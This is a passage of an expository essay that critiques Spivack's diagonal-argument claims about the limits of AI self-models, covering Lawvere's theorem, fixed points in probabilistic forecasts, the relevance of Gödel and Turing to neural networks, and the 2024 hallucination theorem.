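theorem missing_row {A B : Type} (s : A → A → B) (f : B → B)
    (hf : ∀ b, f b ≠ b) : ¬ ∃ a, s a = fun x => f (s x x) :=
  fun ⟨a, h⟩ => hf (s a a) (congrFun h a).symm
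```

The first two lines state the theorem, and `hf` is the assumption that f has no fixed point. The last line proves the theorem by taking a supposed row a and setting x = a, which contradicts `hf`.

Spivack's theorem is Lawvere's obstruction in one particular category, that of Lean's types and functions. Spivack calls his theorem "strictly more general" than Lawvere's because it needs only types and functions, not a cartesian closed category, the setting in which Lawvere first stated his result. But Lean's types and functions do form a cartesian closed category, because the pairs of elements from two types form a type, and so do the functions from one type to another. Lawvere's theorem also covers categories that allow fewer maps, and it needs only pairs, not a cartesian closed category.

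Spivack names the missing row. Lawvere's theorem is usually stated as saying only that some row is missing, but its proof already identifies which one, because the only row it uses is the row for the altered diagonal.

Spivack also misstates Lawvere's theorem. He reports that in any cartesian closed category, every operation on an object with a point has a fixed point. Sets form such a category, but the function that swaps 0 and 1 has no fixed point. Lawvere's theorem also requires a table with a row for every permitted function.

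### A complete self-description with a missing row

Whether the missing row is a gap in self-knowledge depends on what it contains. Consider a robot vacuum cleaner that is always in one of three states: charging, cleaning or stuck. In each state, its owner asks it whether it is charging, whether it is cleaning and whether it is stuck. The table gives its answers:

| State | Charging? | Cleaning? | Stuck? |
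|---|---|---|---|
| Charging | **yes** | no | no |
| Cleaning | no | **yes** | no |
| Stuck | no | no | **yes** |
| Flipped diagonal | no | no | no |

All nine answers are correct, and the owner can always tell from them which state the vacuum is in. A row is still missing, as the theorem requires, but adding it would make the vacuum's self-model worse, because the vacuum would need a state in which it answered that it was in none of its states.

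The same happens whenever the diagonal is correct, meaning that s(a, a) is the only right answer in each state a. The function f then replaces every right answer with a wrong one, so a system loses nothing by not having the altered diagonal as a row.

Suppose the owner now asks whether the brush turns in each state. The right answers are no for charging, yes for cleaning and no for stuck. A vacuum that answers correctly gives these same three answers whichever state it is in, so all its rows are "no, yes, no". The diagonal is also "no, yes, no", so it is one of the rows. Spivack's shorter statement, that no self-model can represent its own diagonal, is therefore false, and the theorem excludes only the altered diagonal.

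The missing row would be worth having if, whatever its state, the vacuum were wrong about the brush in that state. Its diagonal would then be "yes, no, yes", and flipping it would give the truth. No row could be entirely correct. But the manufacturer could fix this by correcting the three entries, and the new table's missing row would be the false one.

A system can also work out a function that is not a row of its table. The vacuum could store the nine answers from the first table, read off the diagonal and reverse each answer on it. A language model could describe its own missing row in one sentence, as the opposite of the answer it gives about each state while in that state. Spivack accepts that one can work out the missing function, but says this has to happen outside the system. The theorem does not imply that, because it excludes the function only from the rows of s, and a system can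 store information in other ways.

### Counting rows

For a finite system, counting shows that rows are missing. With three states and two possible answers, at least five of the eight functions have no row, and flipping the diagonal identifies one of them. In the first table for the vacuum, the other four are the functions with two or three yeses.

Spivack is right that scaling never fills the table. The share of functions that have a row shrinks as states are added, from at most 3 in 8 for three states to at most 10 in 1,024 for ten states. But a light switch's table is also incomplete, since it has two states and at most two of the four possible rows. The limit doesn't depend on Hofstadter's critical point, because even a system with a single state has only one row for two possible functions.

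The theorem also applies equally to self-models that are right 60% and 99% of the time, so it can't show that scaling fails to improve self-knowledge. The useful measure is how many entries are correct, and the experiments on language models measured something close to that.

Spivack supports his claim about scaling with another result, which he calls Reflective Fold Obstruction. It states that if every permitted step preserves some property, no sequence of those steps can remove it. For example, someone who starts at 0 and keeps adding 2 never reaches an odd number. Spivack infers that scaling and further training cannot give a system a deeper type of self-model. This assumes that they preserve the type, as adding 2 preserves evenness. He makes this assumption by describing them as type-preserving operations, but experiments are needed to determine whether training changes a network's type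 of self-model.

### Probabilities and forced choices

The argument needs an operation without a fixed point. If the values are probabilities and the operation must be continuous, there is no such operation. Apart from rounding, a standard neural network computes its probabilities with continuous operations. Suppose a network forecasts the probability p of answering "yes", and the forecast affects the actual probability through some continuous rule. Then at least one forecast is correct. This holds even for a very steep rule such as

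f(p) = 1/(1 + e^(1000(p − 1/2))),

which falls from above 0.9999 at p = 0.49 to below 0.0001 at p = 0.51. It leaves 1/2 unchanged.

Spivack's theorem still gives a missing row in this case, because it allows f to be any function. For example, f could replace every p up to 1/2 with 1 and every larger p with 0. This f has no fixed point, but it jumps at 1/2, so a network limited to continuous operations cannot compute it exactly.

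The jump can return when the system has to give a definite answer. A program that runs a language model may choose each word at random according to the network's probabilities, or always take the likeliest word. Suppose a model forecasts that it will answer "yes" with probability p, and its network then gives "yes" a probability of 1 − p. With random choice, a forecast of 1/2 is correct. If the program always takes the likeliest answer, the model is certain to answer "yes" when p is below 1/2 and "no" when p is above it. At exactly 1/2, a fixed rule for breaking ties also makes the answer certain, so no forecast is correct. Whether a network has a correct self-forecast can therefore depend on how the program turns its probabilities into words.

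### What the proof checker certifies

Lean checks that each step of a proof follows from the definitions and earlier steps, so a mistake in Spivack's proof is very unlikely. But Lean cannot check whether s is a self-model, and the theorem also holds when s has nothing to do with self-knowledge. In the three-line version above, suppose A is the people of a village, s(a, x) is "yes" if a shaves x, and f swaps "yes" and "no". The theorem then states that nobody in the village shaves exactly those villagers who do not shave themselves, which is the conclusion of the barber puzzle.

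Higuchi notes that a checked proof covers a particular statement with particular hypotheses, so one has to compare statements before applying the result in another setting. In *Toward a New Science of Self-Referential Systems*, Spivack argues that formal proof is needed because informal arguments tend to slide between different readings of the same words. His own argument does this when it moves from "this function is not a row of s" to "there is always content about the system that its self-model cannot capture". The Lean theorem proves the first statement, but the vacuum cleaner example shows that the second does not follow from it.

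Elsewhere Spivack separates his theorems from their interpretation more carefully. In the abstract of a related paper, he calls its physical and philosophical readings "interpretive bridges", and in the abstract of his survey for AI researchers, he separates comments on AI from the theorems. He also writes in *Toward a New Science of Self-Referential Systems* that his AI results concern systems expressive enough to model themselves, and are not claims about what today's language models can or cannot do. Whether a particular model qualifies is an empirical question. The table theorem doesn't have this condition, so it also applies to systems as simple as light switches.

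### Does Gödel's theorem apply to a neural network?

Gödel's and Turing's theorems have stronger conclusions than the table argument, but they also require more assumptions. Gödel's theorem applies to consistent theories that contain enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. A language model is a function from text to probabilities and has no axioms. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI*, a set of research notes, concludes that the theorem does not directly apply to such models because it is unclear what consistency would mean for them.

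One could define a theory as every sentence of arithmetic that a model calls true, plus everything that follows from those sentences. But a model may call a sentence true in one conversation and its negation true in another. A single such conflict makes the theory inconsistent, and Gödel's theorem then does not apply. If the theory were consistent and strong enough, there would be a sentence of arithmetic it could not settle, but that would not be an error in the model's account of its own behaviour.

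The theorem does apply when a model writes proofs for a checker such as Lean. Every result that the checker accepts is a theorem of the checker's theory. If that theory is consistent, no model, however large, can get a proof of the theory's Gödel sentence accepted. A human mathematician who submits proofs to the same checker faces the same limit.

Buono's *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) makes a broader claim about systems with finitely many rules for rewriting expressions, among which he counts neural networks. According to his main theorem, every such system that is consistent and expressive enough fails to produce at least one theorem about its own limits.

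Buono's reason is that the rules act on expressions and cannot be used to state facts about the rules themselves. In one of his examples, one rule turns 0 + x into x, and another turns (x + 1) + y into (x + y) + 1. If a and b are new symbols that the rules do not mention, neither rule applies to a + b. Buono argues that the system cannot derive this fact. That is true of a system with only these two rules, but his theorem is about expressive systems. A theory with enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem can encode the rules as numbers and prove by a short calculation that neither applies to a + b, so his reason fails for the systems his theorem is about.

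Buono also states that a program can decide what such a system derives, because it can list all the derivations. Being able to list them is not enough to decide this, as the halting problem shows. He mentions that Gödel's standard argument would also give the result. That argument is sound, but it reintroduces the usual hypotheses, which a network does not meet merely because a computer can run it.

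### Does Turing's theorem apply?

The proof of the halting theorem requires programs with no limit on running time or memory, but an ordinary language model has fixed weights and can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and can take in 1,000 tokens at once. There are 50,000 to the power 1,000 possible texts of that length, a number with 4,699 digits.

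If the program always takes the most likely token and drops the oldest one when the text reaches its maximum length, each text determines the next. The model must then stop or return to an earlier text within as many steps as there are possible texts, and once it returns to one, it repeats the same cycle forever. So one could find out whether the model ever stops, or ever writes a certain word, by running it until it stops or repeats a text. This always works in principle but is useless in practice, because there are far more possible texts than atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰).

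*Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* describes the halting problem as an obstacle to verifying neural networks in general, which is right for networks that can compute without limit. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that a network that feeds its results back into itself can simulate any Turing machine if its units can store numbers with unlimited precision. For a fixed network with inputs of a fixed size, the obstacle is computing time. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, and every known method that works for all such networks takes exponential time in the worst case.

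A model that can write files and read them back is closer to a Turing machine. With unlimited storage, it could carry out any computation, and no general method could predict everything it might do. Every real computer has limited storage, but programmers still find the halting theorem informative because checking all the states of a large memory is infeasible.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Referential K-SAT and the Finite Analogue of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem*, look for a limit that does not depend on unlimited computation. They construct large logical formulas, each a list of conditions with exactly one solution. For any sufficiently small selection of these conditions, another formula contains the same selection but has no solution. A method that reads only that many conditions therefore cannot tell whether a solution exists. From this they infer a limit on machine-learning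 models that work only with local statistics. The theorem limits methods that read a small part of a formula and does not concern self-models. A network that receives the whole formula has the information it needs, though the calculation may still be very long.

### The hallucination theorem

In January 2024 Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli used a diagonal argument to claim that language models must hallucinate, which means presenting false statements as facts. They treated a model as a program that answers every prompt, and the truth as a computable function that gives the correct answer to every prompt. Roughly, their argument runs as follows:

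1. List all the models that a training method could produce as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and list all possible prompts as q₀, q₁, q₂ and so on.
2. Define the correct answer to qₙ as some text that differs from the answers of all the models from h₀ to hₙ.
3. Then each model hₙ is wrong about qₙ and about every later prompt, so it is wrong infinitely often.

The argument is valid, but it constructs the "truth" from the models' answers. If q₀ asks for the capital of France and h₀ answers "Paris", the argument defines the correct answer as something else. The theorem shows that for any such list of models, there is some computable function that none of them matches. It does not show that models must be wrong about capitals or any other subject people ask about. E. Mark Gold proved a related limit on learning in 1967.

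Later work also questioned what the theorem means in practice. In 2025 Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues proved that hallucinations can be made arbitrarily rare if the training data are good and plentiful enough. A model can still make infinitely many errors, because there are infinitely many prompts, nearly all too long for anyone to type. In the same year, Adam Kalai and colleagues pointed out that a program can avoid hallucination by answering from a fixed database, using a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise replying "I don't know". The 2024 definition counts that reply as an error whenever the prompt has another correct answer. Kalai and colleagues traced many hallucinations to tests that reward a lucky guess more than admitting ignorance.

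In practice, the theorem of 2024 therefore mainly limits systems that must always give an answer.

### When a self-model has to fail

Spivack's conclusion has a better defence if the system can act on its self-model. Let a and x now stand for policies the system could adopt, and let s(a, x) be its prediction of whether a will answer "yes" or "no" when given a description of x. If the system can look up these predictions before it acts, then, like the contrary agent, it can adopt a policy c that takes the description of x, looks up s(x, x) and gives the opposite answer.

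The altered diagonal now matches c's actual behavior, so no row of the table predicts c correctly for every input. In particular, the prediction s(c, c) is wrong. A larger self-model does not help, because a similar policy can consult the new model and make its prediction wrong too.

The defence depends on two assumptions that Spivack's theorem does not include. The system must be able to adopt the contrary policy, and it must have access to the prediction before it acts. Neither holds for the vacuum cleaner. Even when both hold, the system can know in advance that c will contradict whatever the table predicts for it.

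Limited resources provide another defence. No general method can predict every program much faster than the program runs. Memory is also limited. If a system has a million bits of memory and keeps its self-model in 1,000 of them, the self-model can distinguish at most 2 to the power 1,000 of the system's 2 to the power 1,000,000 states. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (2024) argues for severe limits of this sort in a general model of physical interactions, and finds that giving more capabilities to the part of a system that monitors the rest does not remove them. Such a self-model must leave out a great deal, although most of that may not matter for predicting the system's behaviour.

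Spivack recommends that people outside an AI system check it, because he thinks the diagonal argument does not limit them in the same way. The table theorem does not support this, because it holds no matter who keeps the table. In *Representational Incompleteness*, Spivack also extends the blind spot to self-models that a system receives from outside. Keeping their predictions and method secret from the system can help outsiders, because the system then has nothing to contradict. The experiments by Blandfort and Pawar give a more practical reason for outside checks, because the average behaviour of other models predicted a model's behaviour better than its own reports did.
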